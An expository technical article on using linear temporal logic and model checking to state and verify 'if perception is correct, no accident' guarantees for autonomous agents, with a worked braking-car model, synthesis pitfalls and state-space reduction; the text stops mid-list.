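# Temporal-Logic Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Agents That Depend on Correct Perception

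## Temporal logic and model checking: the background

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer system behaves. For autonomous agents such as driverless cars, satellites and household robots, engineers often combine linear temporal logic (LTL) with model checking. LTL is a language for stating what must happen over time. Model checking is an automatic search that either confirms such a statement for a model of the system or finds a case in which it fails. The results usually show that the agent causes no accident, provided that what it perceives is correct.

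A proof is useful because a test examines only one sequence of events, and a car on the road can meet any number of others. Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted by Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*). In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that an autonomous robot is correct, or to get it certified. Proving something about every possible sequence of events is a finite task if all the sequences are built from a finite set of situations and steps between them, because a search of that set then covers them all.

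### Systems and their runs

A transition system, or model, consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and the permitted steps between states. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, used this representation for programs of every kind, including robot-driving programs, and required only that the system evolve in discrete steps. A run is an infinite path through the model, starting from an initial state. If the system halts, the run by convention repeats the last state forever.

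A simple model of a car that meets a traffic light has two states, D (driving) and W (waiting at the light), and the car starts in D. From either state, it can switch to the other or stay where it is. A state can have several possible next states because what happens next often depends on the world, here the light, which the designer does not control. The part of a model that represents the world and supplies the agent's inputs is called the environment model.

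An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false in a given state. In D, *moving* is true, and in W, *waiting* is true. If we list only the true propositions at each step, a run becomes an infinite sequence of symbols, which Vardi treats as an infinite word in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*. LTL formulas are statements about such words.

| Formula | Meaning | Driving example |
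|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step (always) | G ¬collision: the car never collides |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step (eventually) | F parked: sooner or later the car parks |
| X p | p holds at the next step | X braking: the car brakes at the next step |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it (until) | stopped U green: the car stays put until the light turns green, and the light does turn green |
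| p W q | as p U q, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever (weak until) | stopped W green: the car stays put until green, for ever if need be |

Some papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. X and U are the basic operators, and the others are defined from them. At position i of a run, p U q is true if q is true at some position j ≥ i and p is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j. F q is defined as *true* U q, G p as ¬F ¬p, and p W q as (p U q) ∨ G p.

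Most useful formulas nest temporal operators. For example, G(waiting → F moving) means that whenever the car waits, it later moves. Without the outer G, the formula means only that if the car is waiting at the first instant of the run, it later moves.

A system satisfies a formula when every one of its runs does, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. The car above fails F waiting because in one run it drives forever, and it fails ¬F waiting because in another it stops at the light. A failed check therefore shows only that at least one run violates the formula, not that all runs do.

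### Safety and liveness

"The car never collides" is a safety property, while "the car eventually parks" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its standard form, based on whether a finite beginning of a run can show that the property has been violated.

A safety property is one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, G ¬collision is a safety property because nothing that happens after a crash can undo it. A liveness property is one that any finite beginning can still be extended to satisfy. F parked is a liveness property because the car could still park, however long it has circled. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property: if the car must park within a hundred steps and hasn't done so by then, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement.

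Many properties are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. The formula stopped U green combines a safety property, that the car does not move before the light is green (stopped W green), with a liveness property, that the light eventually turns green (F green). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

"No accident" is nearly always a safety property, which makes it fairly easy to satisfy. For example, a car that never leaves an empty garage satisfies G ¬collision. A useful specification therefore also includes a liveness property, such as requiring the car to eventually reach its destination.

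### From proofs by hand to automatic search

Before 1977, the theory of program correctness mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli objected that this left out operating systems and real-time programs, which normally keep running. He proposed stating correctness in terms of invariance and eventuality, which make sense for programs that never stop. Invariance means that a condition always holds, and eventuality means that one condition is always followed later by another. He also gave rules for proving such properties.

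Model checking replaced the derivation with an automatic search. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed it in the early 1980s. Clarke and Emerson used a branching-time logic, which can express what is possible from a state, such as "the car can always still reach the hard shoulder". LTL cannot express this because it describes one run at a time. The now-standard method for LTL comes from *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986). For any temporal formula, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the formula is true.

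### The automata method, step by step

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the car at the light satisfies G(waiting → F moving).

The first step is to negate the formula, which gives F(waiting ∧ G ¬moving), meaning that at some point the car waits and never moves again. Any run that satisfies the negation is a counterexample to the original. Negating the formula before building the automaton is also more practical, because it adds only one symbol, whereas building the automaton first and then inverting it can enlarge it exponentially, as Vardi explains.

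Next, the model checker turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton. An ordinary finite automaton reads a sequence symbol by symbol, moves among a few states as it does so, and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state marked "accepting". An infinite sequence has no end, so a Büchi automaton needs another rule: it accepts if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For this example two states are enough, call them *a* and *b*:

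- The automaton starts in *a* and may remain there whatever it reads.
- On reading a symbol where *waiting* is true and *moving* is false, it may step from *a* to *b* instead.
- In *b* it can continue only while *moving* is false. If the car moves, this attempt at reading the sequence dies.

State *b* is the accepting state. The automaton can stay in *b* forever on exactly those sequences in which the car waits at some point and never moves again.

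The model checker then combines the automaton with the model by forming pairs of a model state and an automaton state. The two advance together, and the automaton reads the propositions of the current model state.

| Pair | Pairs that may follow |
|---|---|
| (D, a) | (D, a), (W, a) |
| (W, a) | (D, a), (W, a), (D, b), (W, b) |
| (W, b) | (D, b), (W, b) |
| (D, b) | none |

Combining two Büchi automata generally takes extra bookkeeping, because a combined run must visit each automaton's accepting states infinitely often. Pairing states is enough here because the model has no acceptance condition.

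The last step is to search a finite graph for an accepting cycle. *Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search* (2011), which covers running this search on several processor cores at once, defines an accepting cycle as an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop back to itself. The pair (W, b) qualifies, since it can follow itself. The model states along the way form the counterexample: drive, stop at the light, wait for ever. Counterexamples to LTL formulas can always take this shape, a finite lead-in followed by a loop, because there are finitely many pairs. A run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must therefore visit one of them twice, and the stretch between the two visits is a loop. Vardi notes that the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

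The engineer now has to interpret the counterexample. The car did nothing wrong, but the model allowed the light to stay red forever. Suppose the engineer replaces W with two waiting states, W1 and W2, so that the car enters at W1, can move from W1 to D or W2, and must move from W2 to D. The light now changes after at most two steps. In the new graph, the only reachable pairs containing *b* are (W2, b) and (D, b). (W2, b) leads only to (D, b), which has no successor, so there is no accepting cycle. This proves that every run of the new model satisfies the formula. But the proof relies on the engineer's assumption, written into the environment model, that the light works, so it guarantees nothing at a junction with a broken light.

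The computation needed for model checking depends on the size of the model and the length of the formula. *OCTAL* (2022), a paper on machine learning for LTL model checking, gives the size of the combined graph as the size of the model times up to 2 to the power of the formula's length. Formulas tend to be short, so in practice the model's size is often the bigger problem, because the number of states multiplies with each added component (state-space explosion). Model checkers reduce this problem by generating state pairs only when the search reaches them. They may then find a counterexample long before building the whole graph, but a proof still requires checking every reachable pair.

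### Invariants: the simple case

Much of this machinery is unnecessary when the formula is a plain invariant such as G ¬collision, which has the form G p, where p concerns only single states. One reachable bad state violates the formula, so the model checker doesn't need to look for loops. It starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step, until nothing new appears. If p is true in all the collected states, the invariant holds. If p is false in one of them, the path to that state is a counterexample, and the search finds a shortest one because it reaches states in order of their distance from the initial states. Vardi shows that checking emptiness for ordinary automata on finite sequences reduces to the same reachability search.

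An invariant also has a proof that a person can check without any search. Pnueli states the principle that if p is true at the start, and every permitted step from a state where p is true leads to another such state, then p is always true. Often the property of interest does not meet the second condition, and someone has to find a stronger property that does.

### Which part of an agent the model checker examines

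Luckcuck and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that makes decisions in response to input, independently of human interaction. We can picture such an agent as a loop with three stages. In the sensing stage, cameras, radar and the software behind them turn raw signals into claims about the world, such as "the light is red" or "there is a pedestrian ahead". In the deciding stage, a program picks an action based on those claims and the agent's goals. In the acting stage, the brakes or motors carry out the action. This changes the world, which the sensors then read again.

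Model checking fits the middle stage best. A decision program typically has modest lists of beliefs and actions, and its rules are written down, so it is already close to being a transition system. Sensing is much harder to model. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,000 different values. The main difficulty, though, is that nobody has a formula over pixel values that defines "pedestrian", so there is no definition to check the software against. Acting involves speed, friction and momentum, which vary continuously and call for differential equations. Azaiez and colleagues say this mix of discrete software logic and continuous physical dynamics is one source of scalability problems in verifying robots.

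Engineers commonly keep the agent's decision program but replace its sensors with an environment model. This model supplies the beliefs that the sensors would have produced, often in any combination and at any moment. A proof about the combined system covers what the agent does with its beliefs, but the truth of those beliefs has to be added as an assumption.

### How common the method is

The most recent count, by Azaiez and colleagues, screened 20,764 search results down to 181 papers, published between 2007 and 2024, that apply formal methods to autonomous robots. Model checking appears in 130 of them, or about 72%. Runtime verification, which monitors a system while it operates, appears in 24, and theorem proving, which constructs a formal proof with the help of software, appears in 18. A paper can count in more than one category. To describe the system, 117 papers used states and transitions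 and only 12 used differential equations. To state the properties, 90 used temporal logic (a family that includes LTL and its branching-time relatives) and another 21 used a probabilistic version.

These are initial results, and the search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so the team warns against comparing those three with methods that were not included by name. Model checking's lead over the other two is harder to attribute to the search terms, since all three had the same advantage.

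Only 31 of the 181 papers apply formal methods to a component built on machine learning or similar techniques. Such components now handle much of robot perception. The number of these papers per year has risen since 2018 but did not exceed six in any year up to 2024.

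## Writing "if perception is correct, no accident": a braking car

A conditional guarantee is a formula stating that the outcome is safe on every run where a given condition on perception holds. The sentence "if perception is correct, there is no accident" doesn't specify when perception has to be correct: at the moment of the accident, at every moment up to it, or forever. Each reading gives a different temporal formula, and a model of a braking car small enough to check by hand shows how they differ.

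### The model

The car starts 4 cells from an obstacle that never moves. A state consists of the distance to the obstacle, the car's mode (drive or stopped) and the output of a detector ("seen" or "not seen"). Three rules fix the permitted steps:

- In drive, the car moves one cell closer at each step until the distance is 0.
- If the detector outputs "seen", the car is in stopped mode from the next state on and never starts again.
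- The detector may output either value in any state.

These rules delay braking by one cell, because the car is still in drive when the detector first outputs "seen" and moves once more before it stops. The rule about the detector is the environment model. It doesn't limit how badly the detector can perform, so any safety guarantee needs an assumption. The car can reach 18 of the 20 combinations of five distances, two modes and two outputs. It can't reach the two in which it is stopped at distance 4, because it always starts there in drive.

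*Near* is true when the distance is 2 or less, and *crash* is true when it is 0. *Ok* is true when the detector is right, meaning it outputs "seen" if and only if *near* is true. An error is either a miss (near but not seen) or a false alarm (seen but not near).

| Step | Detector always right | Detector misses once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | distance 4, not seen | distance 4, not seen |
| 1 | distance 3, not seen | distance 3, not seen |
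| 2 | distance 2, seen | distance 2, not seen (miss) |
| 3 | distance 1, seen, stopped | distance 1, seen |
| 4 | distance 1, seen, stopped | distance 0, seen, stopped: crash |

### Three ways to write the guarantee

| Name | Formula | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Implication form | (G ok) → (G ¬crash) | holds |
| Pointwise form | G(ok → ¬crash) | fails |
| Weak-until form | ¬crash W ¬ok | holds |

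The implication form means that if the detector is always right, the car never crashes. Only one run of the model satisfies G ok, the one where the car stops at distance 1. On all other runs G ok is false, so the implication is true.

The pointwise form means that the car is not in a crash at any moment when the detector is right. The run with a single miss violates it because at step 4 the detector correctly outputs "seen" and the car is at distance 0. The formula compares the crash with the detector's output in the same state, but the error that caused the crash came two steps earlier. The same problem arises for any system with momentum. A pointwise formula works better if it allows time for the consequence to occur. For example, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) requires that whenever the camera's classifier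 in an emergency braking system outputs "red", the velocity reaches 0 within 3 seconds.

The weak-until form means that the car never crashes if the detector makes no error, and otherwise does not crash before the first error. By the definition of W, it may crash in the same state as that error. The braking car satisfies the formula because it can reach distance 0 only if it is still in drive at distance 1. This requires the detector to have output "not seen" at distances 4, 3 and 2, and at distance 2 that output is an error.

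### How a later error can excuse an earlier crash

The implication form allows a detector error to excuse a crash that happened earlier. It is logically equivalent to (F ¬ok) ∨ (G ¬crash), which is true if the detector errs at some point or the car never crashes. Any finite beginning of a run, even one that ends in a crash, can therefore be extended with a detector error to make the formula true. This makes the implication form a liveness property, although it looks like a safety property. The weak-until form is a safety property, because once a crash occurs with no error up to that point, no continuation of the run can make the formula true.

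Suppose someone cuts the brake cable, so "seen" no longer has any effect. The detector works perfectly until the car hits the obstacle, but an hour later it fails to see the obstacle the car is resting against. This run satisfies the implication form and violates the weak-until form.

A model checker would still reject this car under either formula, because it examines all runs, and on one of them the detector stays right for ever after the crash. This reasoning generalises:

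- If every run satisfies the weak-until form, every run satisfies the implication form, since a run without errors then has no crash.
- Conversely, suppose some run violates the weak-until form, so that it contains a crash and no error up to then. If the model allows the detector to stay right from there on, some run has the same beginning and no errors at all. That run violates the implication form.

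So the two forms are either both true or both false in any model where perception can stay correct from every state in which it is correct. The braking car is such a model, because its detector may output either value in any state.

A more realistic model might not meet this condition. For example, a crash might destroy the camera, so that the detector outputs "not seen" from the next state on. An error then follows every crash, so every car satisfies the implication form, including the one with the cut cable, which still violates the weak-until form.

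Abadi and Lamport (1995) made the general argument for components of computer systems in *Conjoining Specifications*. Let E be what a component assumes about its environment and M what it guarantees. The implication E → M allows runs on which the component breaks M first and the environment breaks E later. But a component could use this freedom only by predicting that the environment will break E, which it can't do because it doesn't control the environment. They conclude that the implication allows the same implementations as a stricter formula. The car whose crash destroys the camera is an exception because the car influences whether the assumption holds.

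Abadi and Lamport define two stricter operators. One requires M to hold at least as long as E does, which for the car is the weak-until form. The other requires M to hold at least one step longer than E, so an error must come strictly before any crash. In LTL this is ¬crash W (¬ok ∧ ¬crash), and the braking car satisfies it too.

They used the plain implication in their earlier *Composing Specifications*, then adopted the one-step-longer version because it simplifies reasoning about components that depend on each other. In one of their examples, two processes repeatedly copy each other's output, and both outputs start at 0. Each process guarantees that its output stays 0 provided the other's does. Both outputs must then stay at 0, because whichever process changed its output first would violate its guarantee while its assumption still held. Now suppose each process instead guarantees that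 its output eventually becomes 1, provided the other's does. Both outputs can stay at 0 forever without either process violating its guarantee at any instant. This kind of reasoning is therefore easiest when the assumptions are safety properties, as G ok is.

### Allowing the detector to miss once

G ok is a demanding assumption because a single wrong output at any time voids the guarantee. False alarms only make the car stop early, so the weaker assumption G(near → seen), which rules out misses, would be enough to prevent a crash.

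A small redesign weakens the assumption further, because the car then survives any single miss, though not two in a row. The redesign defines *near* as distance 3 or less, so a correct detector outputs "seen" one cell earlier. Without errors, the car stops at distance 2. If the detector misses at distance 3 but not at distance 2, the car stops at distance 1. If it misses at both, the car is still in drive at distance 1 and no output can prevent the crash.

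Write *miss* for near ∧ ¬seen. "No two successive misses" is then G(miss → X ¬miss), and the new conditional guarantee is

G(miss → X ¬miss) → G ¬crash.

This covers many more runs than before, including those with isolated misses and any number of false alarms. Extending *near* by another cell, to distance 4 or less, lets the car survive two misses in a row, though it still crashes after three. However, the detector then has to work at longer range, and the car normally stops further away than it has to. The formula also leaves out how likely two successive misses are, which requires a probabilistic model. Fog that hides an obstacle in one image will probably hide it in the next.

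*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a general version of this tolerance. A k-resilient controller keeps its guarantees if at most k violations of its safety assumptions occur between error-free periods long enough for it to recover.

### Guarantees that hold because the assumption never does

If no run of a model satisfies G ok, the implication form is vacuously true, meaning that it holds whatever the car does. Suppose the modeller forgets to connect the detector, so its output is always "not seen". The model then has a single run, on which the car hits the obstacle. The detector is wrong at distance 2, so G ok is false, and the model checker reports that the guarantee holds. The weak-until form doesn't catch the modeller's mistake either, because the detector's error comes before the crash.

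The standard precaution is to use the model checker to find a run on which the assumption holds. Model checkers search for counterexamples, so the engineer enters the opposite claim, F ¬ok (the detector eventually errs), and hopes that it fails. For the working car, the checker returns a run where the detector is always right. For the car with the unconnected detector, it confirms F ¬ok, which means that no run satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is empty.

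Checking ¬(G ok ∧ F near) is better still, because any counterexample is a run that also contains the danger. Without the F near part, a model in which the car never gets near the obstacle would pass. Abadi and Lamport note the same problem in proofs that one system description implements another, since a contradictory description implies every property but describes no system.

### Putting the assumption in the formula or in the model

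The engineer can also delete every state in which the detector is wrong and check the plain invariant G ¬crash on the remaining states, instead of writing the assumption into the formula. The logic is nearly the same. As Abadi and Lamport point out, proving that a system has a property if an assumption holds is equivalent to proving that the system and the assumption together imply the property. For the original braking car, the deletion leaves 4 of the 18 reachable states and a single run, so a simple search for reachable crash states is enough to check the invariant. This search corresponds to the weak-until form, because it finds every crash that has no error at or before it, even if an error follows.

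A smaller model is a real advantage when the full one is too large to search, but there are disadvantages:

- The formula no longer mentions perception. Someone who reads only that G ¬crash has passed may take a conditional result for an unconditional one.
- The model can't show what happens after a miss, because it no longer contains any misses. Testing a weaker assumption means rebuilding it.
- Deleting states or steps can express only safety assumptions. "The detector is right infinitely often" (G F ok) is a liveness assumption and has to stay in the formula or become a separate fairness condition.

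### An agent that makes its own perception fail

So far, the detector's errors have come from outside the car's program, but many agents influence what they perceive. A fast car blurs its own camera images, and a robot that turns away from an obstacle can no longer see it. Suppose the program switches the camera off at the start of every run, after which the detector always outputs "not seen". The car then crashes on every run, but the implication, weak-until and one-step-longer forms are all true, because the detector is already wrong at distance 2, before the crash.

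The vacuity test catches this program because none of its runs satisfies G ok. But suppose the road may or may not contain an obstacle. If an obstacle comes into view, the program switches the camera off and keeps driving; otherwise it leaves the camera on. The run on the empty road satisfies G ok, so the simple version of the test passes. The version that also requires F near would catch the problem, but only if the engineer thought to use it.

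No engineer would write this program on purpose, but reactive synthesis might produce it. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds the controller from a specification instead of checking one that a person wrote. The algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if "assumption → guarantee" is true whatever the environment does, so it can win by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a victory if no player gets hurt. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end of the match.

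They also give an example in LTL, where r is a request and g is a grant:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The assumption is that requests keep coming but none repeats before a grant, and the guarantee is that a grant follows each request at the next step. A system that never grants a request satisfies the formula, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one before a grant, and both break the assumption.

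Synthesis tools often use GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes much less computation. Under its stricter interpretation of the implication, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The system that grants nothing now fails, because it breaks its guarantee first. But if the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, G(r → F g), granting nothing satisfies the specification again, since there is no moment by which the system has broken the guarantee. For the braking car, the stricter interpretation amounts to the weak-until form, which the program that switches off the camera satisfies.

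Real tools produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a robot that must keep visiting two corners of a small maze. A second robot is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners, so it always clears the way eventually. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to pass, then moves into one of the second robot's target cells and stays there forever. Neither robot completes its task, yet the specification is satisfied. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a physical forklift that sometimes stopped and did not move again. The engineers traced the behaviour through an 80-state controller to the specification, which they then changed.

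#### Remedies

One remedy is to choose assumptions that the system cannot break. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from a specification that no system can meet and compute an assumption that makes it achievable, constrains only the environment and is as weak as possible. According to Bloem and colleagues, it is enough that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, though they consider this condition rather strong. The original braking car meets it because its detector can always be right, but an agent that steers its own camera will often fail it.

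Designers can also test the specification before synthesis. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a method for computing the game positions from which the system can falsify its safety assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use a related test, the well-separation check. They keep the assumptions, drop the system's other obligations and give it an impossible goal. If the system can still win from some reachable state, it must do so by making an assumption fail.

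Other work changes the winning condition. Majumdar and colleagues require a non-conflicting strategy, which always leaves the environment some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm finds the cooperative strategy for the maze and has the same asymptotic worst-case running time as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) instead ranks a system that satisfies its guarantees outright above one that satisfies them only when the assumptions hold. Where neither is possible in the worst case, the system should still succeed for some behaviour of the environment.

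No LTL formula can express that a system is non-conflicting. If every run of a system satisfies an LTL formula, the remaining runs still satisfy it after we remove some. But removing runs can make a non-conflicting system conflicting, by taking away the continuations on which the assumption would have held. A branching-time logic can express the requirement. For the braking car, the check is that from every reachable state where the detector is right, there is some continuation on which it stays right forever. The implication and weak-until forms agree under this same condition. The program that switches off the camera when it sees an obstacle fails the check.

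Conner and colleagues also examine the controller after synthesis. Their software checks for deadlocks, violations of the protocol between the controller and the robot's functions, and traps from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. It does not generate executable code for a controller with a confirmed defect. They compared ways of writing the specification across four domains, including quadcopter flight. Some specifications passed the formal test for having a winning controller but still produced controllers that entered cycles with no route to the goal. Their well-separation check only diagnoses problems, and their audit does not prove that a controller is non-conflicting.

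### From the proved model to the road

A proof about the braking car is a fact about 18 states. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define what it takes to turn such a fact into one about a vehicle. They distinguish the real system w, the environment e it operates in, the model m, and offline material x such as training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, and a proof can establish it. An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable statement about w and e. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, and it must be possible for it to be true and possible for it to be false. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the connection is:

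((m, x) ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ ((w, e, m, x) ⊨ A) ⇒ ((w, e) ⊨ G)

For the braking car, Ĝ is the formula that the model checker confirmed. Besides correct perception, A has to include the conditions that the real car covers at most one cell between two detector outputs, that its brakes work within one step, and that the obstacle doesn't move. The formula doesn't show these conditions because they are built into the model. Testing the perception assumption, *ok*, on a road also requires deciding how many metres count as near and how to measure the true distance.

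One way to support the perception assumption is to prove it separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues separate the neural network that classifies traffic lights from the rest of their emergency braking system. If the rest satisfies "assumption → property" and the network satisfies the assumption, then the whole system satisfies the property, without a search of the combined state space. To verify the network, which is the hard part, they propose grouping similar training inputs that share a label, then using a solver to prove that the network gives that label to every input in the surrounding region.

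The braking system is only an illustration. The researchers proved 177 regions safe for a drone collision-avoidance network with five numeric inputs, far fewer than a camera image has. For 52 of these regions, the proof rules out only particular wrong outputs. There is no guarantee outside the proven regions, so the researchers call for run-time guards that detect unfamiliar inputs and trigger a fail-safe action.

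Researchers seldom state what their guarantees require of perception. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. They gave each assumption one or more tags, 637 in total. Modelling accounts for 53.8% of these tags, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. LTL accounts for only 1.6% of the language features that Li and colleagues needed to formalise the assumptions.

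These figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. The team assigned the tags by hand and warns that it may have put some assumptions about sensing and perception under the broadest tag, system abstraction. Their search terms likely favoured work on modelling and verification over perception, and some papers may have left out assumptions for lack of space. Still, a reader who wants to know whether a published guarantee applies to a particular camera needs the paper to state the assumption.

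Li and colleagues recommend that papers state limits on noise, dropouts and delay, and minimum detection rates for safety-critical objects. They also recommend reporting how the guarantee changes when these conditions tighten or relax. They cite as a good example a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety guarantee holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m. "No two successive misses" has the same form, with m = 2 and k = 1. But a controller can detect that a measurement is missing, whereas the braking car cannot distinguish a missed obstacle from an empty road.

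## Why the number of states explodes, and what a reduced model can prove

With no other cars on the road, the braking car has five distances, two modes and two detector outputs, so it has at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. Suppose the model must include another car, with 40 possible positions, 3 lanes and 10 speeds. That car alone has 40 × 3 × 10 = 1,200 states. Four such cars have 1,200⁴, or about 2 × 10¹², combined states, because any state of one can occur with any state of the others.

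A model checker that examined a million of these states per second would take 24 days to check them all. It also has to keep a record of the states it has already visited, and a plain list of them all would fill more than 10 terabytes, even at 41 bits per state. Adding one more car would require a machine 1,200 times as fast to finish in the same time. Halving the length of a cell to get finer detail doubles the number of positions for each car and multiplies the total number of states by 16.

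This is state-space explosion. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *Model Checking Rational Agents*, describe the number of states as growing exponentially with the number of components that run concurrently. The product of the components' sizes is an upper limit, since some combinations never occur. The braking car, for example, reaches only 18 of its 20 combinations. But excluding impossible combinations may not help much. With four cars, ruling out those that put two cars in the same place removes only about 5% of the total.

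### What the formula adds to the cost

The time for an LTL check grows linearly with the size of the model but can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, because the automaton for the negated formula may need exponentially many states.

In a conditional guarantee, the perception assumptions are part of the formula. Negating "if A and B hold, the car never crashes" gives "A and B hold, and the car crashes at some point". The automaton for the negation checks all of these conditions at once, so its states must record everything relevant about the run so far. It needs two states to record whether the car has crashed. The assumption G ok adds none, because the automaton can check it from the current symbol alone. "No two successive misses" doubles the two states to four, because the automaton must also record whether the last output was a miss. If a vehicle has ten sensors, each with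 its own assumption of this kind, the automaton needs 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states.

An assumption can also make the search shorter, because the automaton abandons a run as soon as the run violates it.

### Searching the same model with less work

Some methods reduce the work without changing the answer. Symbolic search stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. If the braking car started 100 cells away, the formula "in drive, at distance 3 or more" would cover 196 states, and the model checker could compute all their successors in one operation. Bordini and colleagues credit symbolic methods with easing the memory problem. The benefit depends on the formulas staying short, and they can grow very long when the components constrain each other in complicated ways.

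Partial-order reduction applies when components take steps that don't affect each other. If four cars each take one such step, there are 24 possible orders, and all of them end in the same state. The model checker can follow one order and skip the rest if the formula has the same truth value on all of them. This condition normally excludes formulas with the operator X, because skipping intermediate states changes which state comes next. "No two successive misses" uses X, so an engineer who writes the assumption that way may have to give up this reduction. *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2012) combined partial-order reduction with slicing for programs in the agent language GOAL, with performance in line with known results for conventional programs.

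Symmetry reduction uses the fact that identical components are interchangeable. When checking whether the braking car hits any of the four other cars, it doesn't matter which of the four is in which state. Treating rearrangements as a single state cuts the 2 × 10¹² combinations to about 9 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too many for a simple search. The method also fails if the formula or the model distinguishes one of the four cars from the others.

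### Searching part of the model, or one component at a time

Bounded model checking looks for counterexamples up to a fixed number of steps. It typically encodes the question "is there a violation within k steps?" as one large logical formula and passes it to a solver. The method is good at finding errors, but failing to find one proves little by itself. A 3-step search of the braking car finds no crash, because the car needs 4 steps to cover 4 cells. Finding no crash proves safety only when the engineer also knows that k steps are enough to reach every reachable state, and for the braking car k = 4 is enough.

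Another approach is to check components separately, so that their sizes add instead of multiplying. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this for their emergency braking system. Bordini and colleagues suggest verifying a Mars rover's image-processing software, which looks for a safe path, separately from the program that decides what to do. The whole system is safe if both checks succeed, but it may also be safe if one fails, because the engineer may have connected the checks with a condition that is stronger than the controller needs or too weak for it.

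### Reducing a 100-cell braking car

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the question. If the braking car follows the same rules (it moves one cell per step, and one more cell after the detector first outputs "seen") but starts 100 cells from the obstacle, it has 101 possible distances and 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 combinations. The car behaves the same at distances 57 and 58, so the engineer might keep only three zones: *far* (3 to 100), *near* (2 and 1) and *hit* (0). A correct detector outputs "not seen" in *far* and "seen" in the other two.

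The reduced model permits a step between two zones if the car can make that step from at least one distance in the first zone. In drive, the car can therefore stay in *far* (from 58 to 57, say), pass from *far* to *near* (3 to 2), stay in *near* (2 to 1) or pass from *near* to *hit* (1 to 0). The engineer then checks the weak-until form, ¬crash W ¬ok, and the model checker returns a counterexample:

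| Step | State in the reduced model | Movement in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | far, drive, not seen | |
| 1 | near, drive, seen | from distance 3 to distance 2 |
| 2 | hit, stopped, seen | from distance 1 to distance 0 |

In this counterexample, the car crashes even though the detector is right throughout. The crash is possible only because the reduced model treats distances 1 and 2 as the single state *near*. In the full model, a car that has just entered *near* is at distance 2, and it can hit the obstacle only from distance 1. The counterexample is therefore false and does not refute the guarantee.

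Splitting *near* into distance 2 and distance 1 fixes this. If the detector is correct, it now outputs "seen" at distance 2, and the car stops at distance 1 and stays there, so the guarantee holds. The model has 4 distance values (*far*, 2, 1 and *hit*) instead of 101, and 16 combinations instead of 404. It would still have 16 combinations if the car started a million cells away.

Software can automate this procedure, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It checks the reduced model and replays any counterexample in the full model. If the replay fails, the software splits the states that made the false counterexample possible and checks again. This can take many rounds, and in the worst case the software keeps splitting states until it has rebuilt the full model.

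Liveness properties are harder to preserve. In the full model, the car always either gets near the obstacle or stops first. In the reduced model, it can keep driving forever without leaving *far*, because there is a transition from *far* back to itself. Splitting *far* into smaller zones doesn't help unless each zone is a single cell. A better solution is to add a fairness condition that rules out driving in *far* forever, but the engineer has to justify that condition from the full model.

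### When the proof carries over

The reduced car model is an over-approximation, meaning that it permits every run of the full model and perhaps more. Each state s of the full model has a reduced state h(s) that represents it. If s is an initial state, h(s) must be one too, and if the full model permits a step from s to t, the reduced model must permit a step from h(s) to h(t). Every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the full model then has a counterpart h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … in the reduced model. So if each state and its counterpart make the same propositions true, an LTL proof for all the reduced runs also covers all the full runs.

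A conditional guarantee needs slightly less than full agreement, but the direction matters:

- If the detector is right in s, it must count as right in h(s).
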